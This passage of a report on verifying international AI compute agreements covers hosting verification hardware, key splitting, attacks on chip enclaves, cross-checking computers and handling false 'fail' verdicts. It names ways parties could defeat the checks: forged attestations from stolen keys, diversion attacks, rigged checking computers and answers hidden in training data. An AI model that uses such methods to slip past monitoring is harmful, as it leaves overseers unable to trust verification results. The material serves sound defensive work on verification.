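Whoever controls the machines can cut the power, keep the other side's staff out of the building, or attach equipment to the hardware. An enclave can't prevent any of this, so two rivals need to agree on a building and its guards as well as on a program.

### Four places compared

| | Developer's site | Inspector's site | Commercial cloud | Joint data centre in a neutral country |
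|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do secrets leave the developer's building? | No | Yes, encrypted | Yes, encrypted | Yes, encrypted |
| Who could most easily tamper? | Developer | Inspector | Cloud company | Host country, if it gets past both sides' guards |
| Who can stop a run, apart from a developer who withholds the evidence? | Nobody else | Inspector | Cloud company | Inspector or host country |
| Whose courts and agencies have power over the host? | The developer's country's | The inspector's country's | Those of the company's home country and of the country where the servers are | The host country's, unless a treaty grants immunity |
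| How many sites need guards? | At least one per developer | One | One or a few, which the company guards | One or a few |
| What costs the most? | Equipment and guards at every site | One building and secure transport | Rent | A new building and guards from both sides |

Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector who hosts the machines at its own site can choose processors and network chips from a supply chain it trusts, and can save money by copying only one *pod*, a group of AI chips that work closely together. But a developer won't want to send its weights, even encrypted, to a rival's building. The arrangement works better when the inspector is a national regulator. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin report, suggests that a regulator could build the facility and let industry and civil society groups verify that it can't expose private data.

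A commercial cloud is the quickest option, and most of the trials used one, but governments can legally compel the provider to help them. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if the servers are abroad, such as in Switzerland. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. If the enclave stays secure, the company can hand over only encrypted evidence, but a government might also make the company give its agents access to the machine.

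A court could also forbid the host from deleting the evidence. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted.

A treaty can limit such powers. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and a 2017 agreement protects the servers much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's authorities can't enter without Estonia's permission. This is a useful precedent, although Estonia was protecting only its own data. The Oxford Martin report compares verification sites to embassies, but warns that a host state can still seize the site by force. Even without seizing the site, the host can restrict which people and equipment get in, and monitor the signals that come out.

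### The mutually verified data centre

The Oxford Martin report proposes that a neutral country or an international institution control a data centre, and that both sides verify and monitor the site. The site would mainly run checks on evidence that developers deliver from their own data centres. After each check, the site would delete the evidence in a way that both sides can verify.

A new building is easier to trust than an existing one. Converting an existing data centre might save little, because inspectors would have to check all of it. Baker and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and they suggest similar inspections for data centres.

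When the equipment arrives, inspectors from both sides would check every machine and cable against the plans and attach seals that show tampering. After that, they would return only when somebody wants to replace hardware, when one side demands an inspection, or at random times. Between visits, cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors would monitor for tampering.

In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. The site might have no network connection, in which case couriers would bring the encrypted files and the keys separately. Each side might also keep the right to erase or even destroy every device with memory if someone attacks the building.

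According to the report, construction could plausibly start immediately. A "crash program" for a few important data centres might take about a year, and a sturdier system covering more chips might take one to three years of intense effort. These estimates seem optimistic, since according to the same report the security problems have no publicly known robust solution and it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build such a facility. Scher and Thiergart include mutually trusted data centres among the mechanisms whose development has to start early.

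The cost depends largely on how much training the program has to replay. In the compute-cap example, repeating ten sampled hours of training within 17 days would take ten racks of 72 H100s, or 2.4% as many chips as the developer used. If three parties each repeat the work on their own machines, the figure rises to 7.2%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims to keep the cost of all verification equipment below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The building and guards would cost extra, but several developers could take turns using one site.

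The Oxford Martin researchers also consider moving some AI training into neutral data centres. The evidence could then be checked without leaving the building, and a state that quit the agreement would lose the chips it kept there. That would make the agreement more stable but also give states a strong reason not to join.

### A small room inside each developer's facility

The system overview instead puts the check, and the computers that must agree on the verdict, in a sealed room on the developer's premises, possibly as small as three server racks. Secrets then never leave the building, even in encrypted form. This matters because someone who copies encrypted weights in transit can keep them for years and wait for a stolen key or a flaw in the encryption.

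The drawback is that this takes many rooms, and each is another place where the developer's secrets could leak, because it contains equipment that the inspector controls and that works directly on those secrets. Guards are also expensive. Keeping one guard from each side at a single door around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks. Ten rooms would need about ninety people. The overview leaves open whether governments would prefer many rooms or a few shared ones with a secure way of delivering the evidence.

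I think the choice of who hosts the hardware and holds its keys depends on what the inspector needs to keep secret. A check on a compute cap needs no secret test, so the inspector brings almost nothing worth stealing, while the developer brings its weights and logs. Using a room on the developer's premises therefore protects the side with more to lose, provided the inspector's guards and computers can prevent a false pass. If the inspector also brings secret test questions, both sides have something worth stealing, and the case for a neutral site is much stronger.

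### Splitting the key

A developer who keeps the only key to the evidence can block any check by withholding the key. To prevent this, the sides can split the key into shares when the developer deposits the evidence.

*Secret sharing* makes it possible to choose how many shares are needed to recover the key. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The developer draws the line y = 42 + 5x, keeps the point at x = 1, which is 47, and gives the inspector the point at x = 2, which is 52, and the host the point at x = 3, which is 57. The developer and the host can work out the slope, (57 − 47) / 2 = 5, and then the key, 47 − 5 = 42. One point doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could have any value at x = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and they let the other parties check that their shares are genuine.

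The last column of this table assumes that each share is out of reach on 1% of days, independently of the others:

| Shares needed | Who can block a check? | Who can open the evidence against whom? | Days without a usable key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's and inspector's | Either of them | Nobody | 2% |
| Developer's, inspector's and host's | Any of the three | Nobody | 3% |
| Any two of the three | Nobody alone | Any two against the third | 0.03% |

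Accepting any two of the three key shares is the most reliable rule, but it is dangerous for the developer because the inspector and the host could combine their shares on an ordinary computer, outside the enclave, and read the weights. Requiring shares from both the developer and the inspector prevents this, but either can then refuse. The Oxford Martin report discusses the same problem for keys that license AI chips: when every key is necessary, each holder has a veto, and destroying one storage site can stop the system for good. Backup copies help against accidents, but each one increases the risk of theft.

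The sides can set different rules for different actions. Opening the evidence or replacing hardware could require consent from both, while either could erase the machines alone in an emergency. A developer who expects a "fail" might then erase the machines halfway through a check. But the inspector would still have the commitments and the developer should still have the original records, so the sides could repeat the check. The agreement could treat an unjustified erasure as a refusal to cooperate.

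### From delivery to removal

Joint work on the equipment is risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly developed mechanism and use it to feign compliance. Inspectors could also learn what security systems a data centre has. The sides could buy more machines than they need and choose at random which ones to install, as with the copies of a warhead detector. In the system overview, the optical parts that control where data goes are easy to swap, so either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice. How to install each party's computers securely is still an open question.

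Power lines can leak data because a chip's power use varies with its work. According to the Oxford Martin report, someone who measures a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it even when confidential computing is on. Filters on the power lines can suppress these signals. Manufacturers make the best filters in small numbers and mostly by hand, so there are probably enough for a room with three racks but not for a whole data centre.

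AI chips also break fairly often. An inspector would have to watch every replacement, and nobody yet knows how much time this would take. A broken drive may still contain evidence, so the staff would have to destroy it on site.

The overview suggests teams of guards with diverse backgrounds who watch each other, so that a spy would have to deceive or recruit colleagues from the other side. Sensors are harder to arrange than guards, because cameras in a room with no outside connection can't send pictures to the inspector, and somebody could use a connection to smuggle out secrets. The overview proposes sensors that would send the inspector only an alarm.

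After each run, the staff could erase the machines by overwriting their memory with random data, as in the test for hidden models. Overwriting a whole pod's working memory takes tens of minutes, and overwriting its drives takes hours. Drives may also have spare capacity that nobody can overwrite. CIVET avoided this problem by using machines without drives, which would work here if their working memory can hold a checkpoint of about five terabytes.

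The sides also need to agree in advance on what happens to the hardware afterward. The inspector would like to take it away and check it for tampering, but the developer won't let a machine that has held its weights leave the building. Instead, the inspector can take apart the unused spares, and both sides can watch the used machines being destroyed. Inspecting the spares won't reveal whether anyone tampered with the used machines after installation, so the inspector has to rely on the guards and seals for that.

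### What "neutral" can mean

A neutral host still depends on other countries for its chips. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are American companies, and Huawei, the best-known alternative, is Chinese. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. A host might therefore need American permission for its first delivery and for spare parts. The US restrictions of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips could cause further difficulty if a Chinese developer wanted to use the site.

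The Oxford Martin report leaves the choice of host to the negotiators and says hosting would probably bring little diplomatic or military power. It adds that having several sites in different countries would stop any one host from threatening a shutdown to extract concessions. But sites that all buy chips from the same company would still share a weakness.

An international body could operate the hardware, with a national government providing only land and legal immunity. The IAEA has long experience with inspectors, seals and cameras, though not with AI chips. Singapore also has some relevant experience, since its AI Safety Institute took part in the Google trial. Either would have ties to both the US and Chinese governments, and both governments could pressure it. It therefore seems more realistic to look for a host that can do no worse than stop a check, because it can't read the evidence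 or change the verdict, than for one with no interests of its own.

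## Can rival states rely on the enclave's chips?

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. AMD, Intel and Nvidia put these keys into their chips and certify them, and customers can't check how they do it. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any program without having the chip. In the compute-cap example, a developer with this power could write a report with the hash of the agreed program, the inspector's nonce and the verdict "pass" without running anything in an enclave. An inspector with the same power could pass off an ordinary computer as the agreed enclave and read whatever the developer sent to it.

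A Chinese developer has to consider that a US agency might get hold of these American companies' keys, with or without their help. An American developer would have the same worry about an enclave from Huawei. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on manufacturers from one country.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, lists what users have to trust: that AMD's factories did not put a backdoor in the silicon, that AMD keeps its root keys safe and issues genuine certificates, and that the chip's firmware has no exploitable flaws.

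The two sides can shorten this list a little. If they record each chip's public key when they install the machines, and accept only those keys, a forged certificate for another chip is useless. But a manufacturer that kept a copy of a chip's secret could still sign reports with the recorded key. Gloria Z mentions *physically unclonable functions*, which derive a key from tiny random differences between chips, so the manufacturer doesn't choose it. Even then, a dishonest manufacturer might design the chip to reveal its key.

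### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 broke

Stealing keys doesn't require the manufacturer's help. Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks on the enclaves in Intel's and AMD's server processors:

| Attack | Affected enclaves include | What failed | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Physical access |
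| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Secrecy of protected memory, including attestation keys | Physical access |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | The same secrecy, on newer servers | Physical access |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Correct execution of the protected program | Control of the host's software |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | The guarantee that memory is up to date | Brief physical access and control of the host's software |

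TEE.fail is the most worrying of these for a joint check. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Keys stolen in the attack could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, according to SC Media. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, also allowed researchers to forge attestations on Intel TDX but had a more limited effect on AMD's enclaves, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

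The equipment for these attacks is cheap enough that cost wouldn't stop a government or even a determined employee. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* puts the cost at under $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap. The hardware for DDRop costs less than $200.

AMD patched StackWarp, which SecurityWeek describes as a way to undermine its enclaves without seeing the decrypted memory. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the physical attacks are outside the scope of the company's protection, and AMD told the researchers it had no plans to mitigate them, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Both companies gave a similar answer about DDRop. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a proper fix would require changes to the processor's memory encryption. An earlier Intel enclave for consumer computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued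 it, partly because the protection slowed it down.

The companies' position is reasonable for the product they sell. A cloud customer mostly fears a dishonest administrator or an intruder on the network, and a locked cage with a camera deals with most of the remaining risk. Under a treaty, however, the party with a reason to attack may own the building that houses the chips. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but this isn't very reassuring, because a state that had used it would keep that secret.

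*TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, because the attacker has to install something on the machine. But those guards don't protect a machine before it arrives. If someone copies its attestation key in a warehouse, the copy may work for as long as both sides accept that key. The two sides would therefore have to protect the machines from the factory onwards, or at least choose them at random from a large stock.

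An attacker can also use a stolen key far from the guarded building. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on *diversion attacks*, in which an attacker redirects a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection, and none prevented these attacks. The attestation shows which software is running, but not where. This is another reason to accept only recorded chips and to have people check that they are still in the room.

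### Open designs and guarded data centres

Gloria Z doesn't think these attacks are a reason to give up on enclaves, because complex systems always have bugs and years of attempts to break them can make them better. She thinks the bigger problem is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Even if a manufacturer let an inspector into its factory, everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

Gloria Z's preferred remedy is open silicon, meaning chip designs that anyone can read. OpenTitan is an open design for a small security chip, and Caliptra is one for a security block inside a larger processor. Some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. She expects security hardware to develop as encryption algorithms and the Linux kernel did, where parties that didn't trust each other depended on the same technology and so ended up with something everyone could inspect.

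These designs would help protect attestation keys, because a key inside such a block never has to pass through the server's main memory, where the physical attacks of 2025 could reach it. The developer's weights and logs would still have to pass through that memory. Somebody also has to certify the keys, and Gloria Z herself calls the manufacturers' control over keys the biggest open question.

Publishing a chip's design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of the impurities that make silicon conduct. The layout stayed the same, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A state that controls a factory could presumably hide sabotage at least as well.

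Petrie and colleagues, who proposed attaching a secure processor to every AI chip, want new hardware with an open design from the start. Its designers can assume from the beginning that the machine's owner is an attacker, an advantage that nobody can add to an existing chip. But new AI hardware takes years to design, manufacture and install, and someone could still sabotage it in the factory.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), Aarne, who also worked on the secure processor, starts from technology that companies already sell. Processors, GPUs and network chips can each attest to their identity and software. He proposes extending these separate attestations to a whole data centre and combining them with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and entry controls that they can verify. A laboratory could then continuously show a regulator that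 it was meeting its security requirements. Customers might want this too, which would help pay for it.

Cameras and entry logs would make it much harder to attach equipment to a server unnoticed, so Aarne's proposal addresses the weakness that Intel and AMD exclude from their protections. It still relies on the manufacturers' keys and on the chips inside the cameras. It also needs research and precise standards before governments can require it.

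### Three computers that have to agree

Cankaya, who wrote the system overview, thinks researchers should put far less effort into designing a processor that two rival states can both trust. Proving that a chip has no hidden function is extremely difficult, and nuclear inspectors made little progress on it with much simpler electronics. He points out that even preparing a chip for one country's own security agencies can take years. His alternative needs each side to trust only its own computer:

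1. At least three small groups of computers stand in a sealed, guarded room in the developer's data centre. The developer trusts one group, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. They have different suppliers, hardware and software.
2. Glass splitters copy the inspector's hashes and the developer's matching records to all three groups, so they receive identical inputs.
3. Each group checks the records and works out its own verdict.
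4. More splitters copy each group's answer to the others. The room releases a verdict only if all the answers are the same.
5. If the answers differ, no verdict leaves the room, and the disagreement leads to an investigation.

The only equipment both sides have to trust is the glass splitters, the one-way links and the enclosure. These have no logic that could contain a hidden program.

The replay is harder to arrange, because it needs fast AI chips and Cankaya doesn't consider a chip trustworthy unless the country relying on it also made it. By this standard even the United States couldn't fully trust Nvidia's chips, most of which come from factories in Taiwan. He therefore divides each group into a small trusted unit, which he calls the instructor, and fast untrusted chips, which he calls the executor. To check an hour of training, they would work like this:

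- The instructor gives the executor the checkpoint from the start of the hour, the training data and the settings. It keeps back the checkpoint that the developer claims to have reached at the end.
- The executor repeats the training and returns its own final checkpoint.
- The instructor compares the two checkpoints.

The executor never receives the claimed result, so the easiest way for it to match an honest claim is to do the computation. The instructor only has to move, hash and compare data, and many more countries can make a chip for that than can make a modern GPU.

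To withhold the answer from the executor, the instructor should calculate the hash of the returned checkpoint itself. If the executor did this, the whole answer would be a 32-byte hash, which a dishonest developer could easily hide in the training data. Hiding a five-terabyte checkpoint would be much harder. Hashing that much data at 100 gigabits per second would take about seven minutes, which is short compared with the replay.

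Each hour of training starts where the previous one ended, so an executor that has already replayed the hour from 3 to 4 o'clock has seen the correct answer for the hour from 2 to 3. The sides would need to erase the executor's memory between replays or avoid checking neighbouring hours in this order.

### Where the cross-checks could fail

Three computers offer little extra protection if they have the same flaw. The developer can rig its own computer, so only the inspector's and the third party's computers protect the inspector. Suppose each of these two has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets a forbidden run pass. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both computers fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. An additional 2% chance of a flaw common to both, such as one in a shared software library, raises the probability of a false pass to about 3%, most of it from the shared flaw.

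Different teams can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. The three computers would also implement the same specification, so they would all reproduce any error in it.

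The fast chips create a similar problem. If all three groups use the same model of Nvidia GPU, their results are more likely to match to the last bit, but one hidden function in that model could corrupt all three results. A Chinese inspector would probably want at least one executor to use Chinese chips. Those chips would have to imitate the rounding of the developer's GPUs, and the imitation may be slow. Using different chips therefore improves security but makes it more likely that results will differ even when nobody cheats.

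Either side can also cause a disagreement on purpose. The developer can rig its own computer to answer "pass" whenever the correct verdict is "fail". The answers then differ, so no verdict leaves the room. An inspector that wants to delay a competitor can do the same by rigging its computer to answer "fail" whenever the correct verdict is "pass". The sides could repeat the check on spare computers with the same evidence and nonce. An accidental fault would probably disappear, but a rigged computer might give the same wrong answer again.

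If the verdict needed only two of the three computers to agree, no side could block it alone, but the developer and the third party could release a false pass over the inspector's objection. Requiring all three to agree seems better for a treaty, since the inspector would at least know from a disagreement that something is wrong.

The developer faces a different danger, because the inspector's computer works directly on its weights. Cankaya argues that a state in a treaty wants to cheat without anyone noticing, so it has to succeed on every attempt. Cheating is a bad bet if

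p × C > G,

where p is the probability of getting caught, C is the cost of getting caught, and G is the expected gain. With several layers of checks, p doesn't have to be close to 1.

This argument works quite well against a developer that would need to cheat repeatedly to gain an advantage. It is weaker against an inspector who wants to steal a model, because one success may be enough. Cankaya also acknowledges that a state could practise in secret on a copy of the room and use only the attacks that worked reliably. The output gate therefore has to work even if the inspector's computer is hostile.

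Tripling the equipment is affordable if the program checks few enough samples. In the compute-cap example, replaying ten sampled hours within 17 days on three sets of machines took 7.2% as many chips as the original training run. Checking five hours would halve this to 3.6%, but if a third of the hourly records were false, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 98% to 87%. The sides would still need to pay for three independently written sets of software, and for new versions of each whenever the rule changes. Cankaya gives cost targets for his system but hasn't shown that a complete one would meet them.

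Nobody has built the complete room. Aircraft and railways have long used redundant computers that compare their results, but mainly to protect against accidents, not sabotage. A research design called SAFER PATH spreads a computation over untrusted processors because some might contain hidden functions. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it didn't test whether using different hardware provides the protection. Cankaya leaves open how to power the computers and which device should send in the data before the splitters copy it. He hopes to use ordinary components and deploy the system within weeks or months, which seems optimistic given these gaps.

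Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the enclave, because the inspector could check a proof on its own computer, but they are still very slow to produce. The overview cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. That chip could run the pass in well under a second, so the proof took thousands of times longer. Standard zero-knowledge systems also reveal the model's architecture, and proving a training step with exactly the same rounding would be even harder.

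### A regulator needs less than a treaty

For a national regulator checking a company, commercial enclaves are probably good enough if the building has guards and the regulator accepts only registered chips. To cheat, the company would need to bribe or deceive people, tamper with hardware and keep its employees quiet. The regulator can also fine the company, search its offices and question its staff. Aarne's combination of attestations, cameras and entry controls suits this case well, and companies could introduce it gradually.

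A regulator in a country without its own chip manufacturers is in a weaker position. A European regulator checking an American company on American chips might trust the chips to be secure against the company but not against the US government. This may not matter for most rules, since the US government has little reason to help a company evade a European reporting threshold. If a rule affected national security, the regulator could ask for a second computer that includes a small unit from a European supplier.

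Rival states should assume that the other side can influence manufacturers and get access to machines before delivery. Gloria Z doubts the market will protect against this, because a company gains little from making a commercial product resistant to the most capable governments. For a treaty between the United States and China, the cross-checked room therefore looks more promising than any single commercial enclave. The room might still use enclaves inside each group of computers as an extra obstacle, as long as the verdict doesn't depend on one manufacturer's key.

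Open silicon would be useful in that room too, because each side could study a published design for the small unit and have it made in its own country. Neither would have to trust the other's factory, which avoids the main objection to a jointly trusted chip. But if all three parties used the same design, any flaw in it would affect all of them, so at least one should use a different design.

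## Does a failed verdict mean the rule was broken?

An honest developer can get a "fail" verdict even when the two sides have agreed on the program and can rely on the computers that run it. The inspector can't read the evidence to find out whether the developer broke the rule, so the two sides need ways to narrow down the cause without revealing the evidence.

### What can cause a fail

In the compute-cap example, assume that the program releases "fail" if the total is too high or if a replayed stretch of training doesn't match the record. Any of these could then be the cause:

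| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Real violation | The developer used 2 × 10^26 operations |
| Missing or damaged record | A disk failure destroyed two weeks of logs, and the program counted those days as if the chips had run at full speed |
| Hardware fault | A defective chip got a sum wrong, during either the training or the check |
| Numerical differences | The replay added numbers in a different order and rounded them differently |
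| Bug | The program counted one log file twice |
| Badly drawn threshold | The developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the cap but inside the 10% margin |
| Tampering | The inspector rigged the replay to delay a competitor, or the developer bungled an attempt to hide part of the run |

The program can sort out a few of these by itself, for example by returning "error" when a file doesn't match its commitment. Hardware faults are harder to sort out because a chip can return a wrong number without crashing or giving any warning, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent data corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions to a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly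 jumped above ten million.

Developers don't always notice when a machine is defective. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared the same training on healthy and defective machines. The training error stayed similar, but the weights drifted apart. A developer could therefore commit in good faith to a record that no healthy chip can reproduce.

The same paper cites Google's estimate that a corruption event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. At that rate, a 90-day run would have 6 to 13 events. If each one spoiled one of the 2,160 hourly records and nobody noticed, a check that replays ten random hours would include a spoiled record about 3 to 6% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because developers catch many of these events and repeat the affected steps.

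### Why most fails can be false alarms

How much a fail proves depends on how common violations are. As a hypothetical example, take a program that runs 1,000 checks, catches 90% of violations and wrongly fails 0.5% of honest cases:

| | If 1% of cases are violations | If 0.1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that fail | 9 of 10 | 0.9 of 1, on average |
| Honest cases that fail | about 5 of 990 | about 5 of 999 |
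| Share of fails that are real | about 65% | about 15% |

The general formula is

share of fails that are real = d × v / (d × v + f × (1 − v)),

where v is the share of cases that are violations, d is the chance of catching one, and f is the false-alarm rate.

The two sides can measure how often honest runs fail (f) by testing the system, but they will probably disagree about how likely cheating was before the verdict (v). After a fail, an inspector who had put that chance at 20% would be 98% sure the developer cheated, while one who had put it at 0.1% would still think the developer was probably innocent.

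Google's engineers saw mostly false alarms when they trained Gemini 2.5. Their software immediately repeated any training step with suspicious numbers. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this happened for about 0.25% of steps, and only 6% of those repeats were due to real hardware corruption. In a million steps, that would be 2,500 repeats and 150 real faults. Google could tolerate so many false alarms because repeating a step takes little compute, but a false accusation between rival states would have serious consequences.

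Detectors can be much more selective. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy training steps, and caught 63% of the planted faults in one small model and 71% in another. Even at that false-alarm rate, a check that tested 300 steps and failed the developer whenever one of them looked wrong would fail an honest developer about 17% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate of the whole check at 0.5%, the rate for each step would have to be about one in 60,000.

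### Running the check again

The obvious response to a fail is to repeat the check, changing one thing at a time.

The sides first run the program again on the same machine. This clears up *transient* faults, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in memory. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) distinguishes these from intermittent and permanent faults, which often come from hidden defects or ageing circuits. A chip with a permanent fault may produce the same error again, while one with an intermittent fault may work correctly the second time.

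The sides therefore also run the check on different hardware. Salpekar and colleagues describe a similar method at Meta, where engineers run identical training on many servers and look for servers whose checkpoints differ. The engineers traced the 37 interruptions to seven servers, although some investigations took several days. Google compares checksums from individual chips and now finds a faulty one within minutes.

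The next step is to run a second program, which a separate team has written from the same agreed test, because bugs and broken chips can look alike. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly hashing several copies of a model during training to confirm that they were still identical. The hashes exposed both a machine with faulty arithmetic and subtle bugs in the training software.

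The results of these reruns point to different causes:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same machine passes the second time | Transient or intermittent fault in the checking machine |
| The same machine fails again, but other hardware passes | Lasting fault in the checking machine, or tampering with it |
| All hardware fails with the first program, but the second program passes | Bug in one of the programs |
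| Everything fails | Violation, false or damaged record, fault in the developer's chips during training, or a mistake in the agreed test |

Reruns are very useful even if they miss some causes of false alarms. Suppose they clear nine out of ten false alarms and no real violations. In the hypothetical example with 0.1% violations, the share of fails that are real would rise from 15% to 64%.

Reruns on other machines can't clear an honest developer whose own chip made the mistake, because the wrong number is part of the committed record. Every healthy machine will produce a different number, just as it would if the record were forged. Replaying more samples helps in this case. With hourly commitments, one false record can hide at most an hour of training. On 30,000 H100s that is about 10^23 operations, or 0.1% of the cap, so a single mismatch matters only if there are others. If a third of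 the records are false, ten more random replays will almost certainly find another. If a chip made one isolated mistake, all ten will probably match. This reasoning wouldn't work for a ban on certain training data.

### A program that names the failing check

If the reruns all fail, the sides can run a diagnostic program on the same evidence. It releases one item from a short list, such as "total too high", "gap in the logs" or "replay doesn't match". A list of eight items reveals at most three bits. If several items apply, the program should always release the one listed first, so that the choice can't carry a hidden message. Both sides need to audit this program before the first check, because it reads the same secrets as the main one.

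The developer can safely receive much more detail, since the evidence belongs to it. An encrypted report like the one Rowstron's AI auditor writes could list the exact records that failed, which would help an honest developer find the broken disk or chip. But it would also show a dishonest developer what the program had detected and which excuse would fit, so the sides could ask the developer for its explanation before they release the report.

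### Refereed delegation

Reruns can also end in a disagreement. Suppose the developer's and the inspector's computers in the sealed room both replay the same hour of training and get different results. At least one result is wrong. A referee could replay the whole hour, but would need a machine as powerful as theirs. *Refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed, lets a referee with a small computer settle the disagreement.

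The two computers start from the same state, and each commits to a hash of its state after every step. If they end in different states, there must be a step at which they first diverged. The referee finds such a step by halving the disputed stretch. With 16 steps and a disagreement that begins at step 11, it would go like this:

| Round | The referee compares the hashes after | Result | The disputed stretch is now |
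|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 8 | same | steps 9 to 16 |
| 2 | step 12 | different | steps 9 to 12 |
| 3 | step 10 | same | steps 11 to 12 |
| 4 | step 11 | different | step 11 |

The computers report the same state before step 11 and different states after it, so the referee only has to compute that one step. Narrowing a million steps down to one takes 20 rounds, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

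At Gensyn, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to AI training in *Verde*. Hashing a large model after every step takes too long, so their version saves a limited number of checkpoints. The referee finds the first interval where the two computers' checkpoints diverge, and both computers repeat only that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints. This continues until the disagreement is narrowed to a single training step. With 100 checkpoints per round, narrowing a million steps to one takes three rounds, and each computer repeats less than 1.1% of the training. With 20 per round, each repeats less than 6% but needs about a fifth of the storage.

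A single step of training a large model is still a lot of work, so Verde then searches within it. The step consists of many *operators*, such as multiplying two matrices. Each computer sends hashes of every operator's inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first difference:

- If the operators themselves differ, the referee checks which one belongs to the agreed model.
- If the inputs differ, the referee checks which input matches the data that both computers had already accepted.
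- If only the outputs differ, the referee computes the operator.

According to Arun and colleagues, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They put the method's total computation at less than ten times the original, compared with at least 10,000 times for a zero-knowledge proof. An honest computer always wins the dispute, even if it is outnumbered. But if every computer returns a wrong result, the referee will still accept one of them.

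All this requires honest computers to get identical results, so Verde adds numbers in a fixed order, as in Gensyn's *OPEN-1B* project. Training a model with a billion parameters this way took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. At the lower figure, a 90-day run would take 150 days. The 2025 version also handled only one GPU per computer and only 32-bit arithmetic. These measurements show how much exact agreement slows training, but they don't test the dispute procedure against an opponent trying to defeat it.

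In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) accept small numerical differences instead. They measured how much each operator's results normally vary between four types of GPU and allow disputes only over larger differences. In tests on four finished models, repeatedly halving the disputed computation took 11 to 13 rounds to reach a single operator, and the system never raised a dispute against an honest run. If a calculation of the largest possible rounding error doesn't settle the last step, a committee recomputes that step and votes. The system assumes the model's weights are public, so anyone can serve on the committee.

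### Who may see the disputed step?

The weights are secret in a joint check, but Verde's referee may need the actual inputs of the disputed operator, which for a matrix multiplication can include some of the weights. The sides can limit how many weights the referee sees by splitting the operator further, down to a single output number. In a hypothetical model with 4 × 10^11 weights and matrix rows of 16,384 weights, the referee would see 16,384 weights when computing one such number.

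This is harmless once, but a rigged inspector's machine could force a dispute over a different row each time by giving a wrong answer for it, and so extract the model piece by piece. The referee should therefore be another agreed program inside the sealed room, and it should announce only which computer was wrong. The last step is small enough for the simple trusted units that Cankaya calls instructors.

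The referee can't determine whether the losing computer was broken or rigged, or settle the dispute if both computers agree with each other but not with the developer's record. To search the record in the same way, the sides would need the developer to have committed to a compact fingerprint of the training state after every step. The search could then show whether the trouble began with one wrong sum, as a defective chip would produce, or with a state unrelated to the previous one.

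### Disclosure in stages

The two sides can arrange these steps so that each reveals a little more, and stop as soon as they have an explanation. For the compute cap, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the inspector learns | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass, fail, undecided or error | 2 bits |
| Reruns | Which of the four results in the earlier table occurred | 2 bits |
| Diagnosis | Which of eight checks failed | 3 bits |
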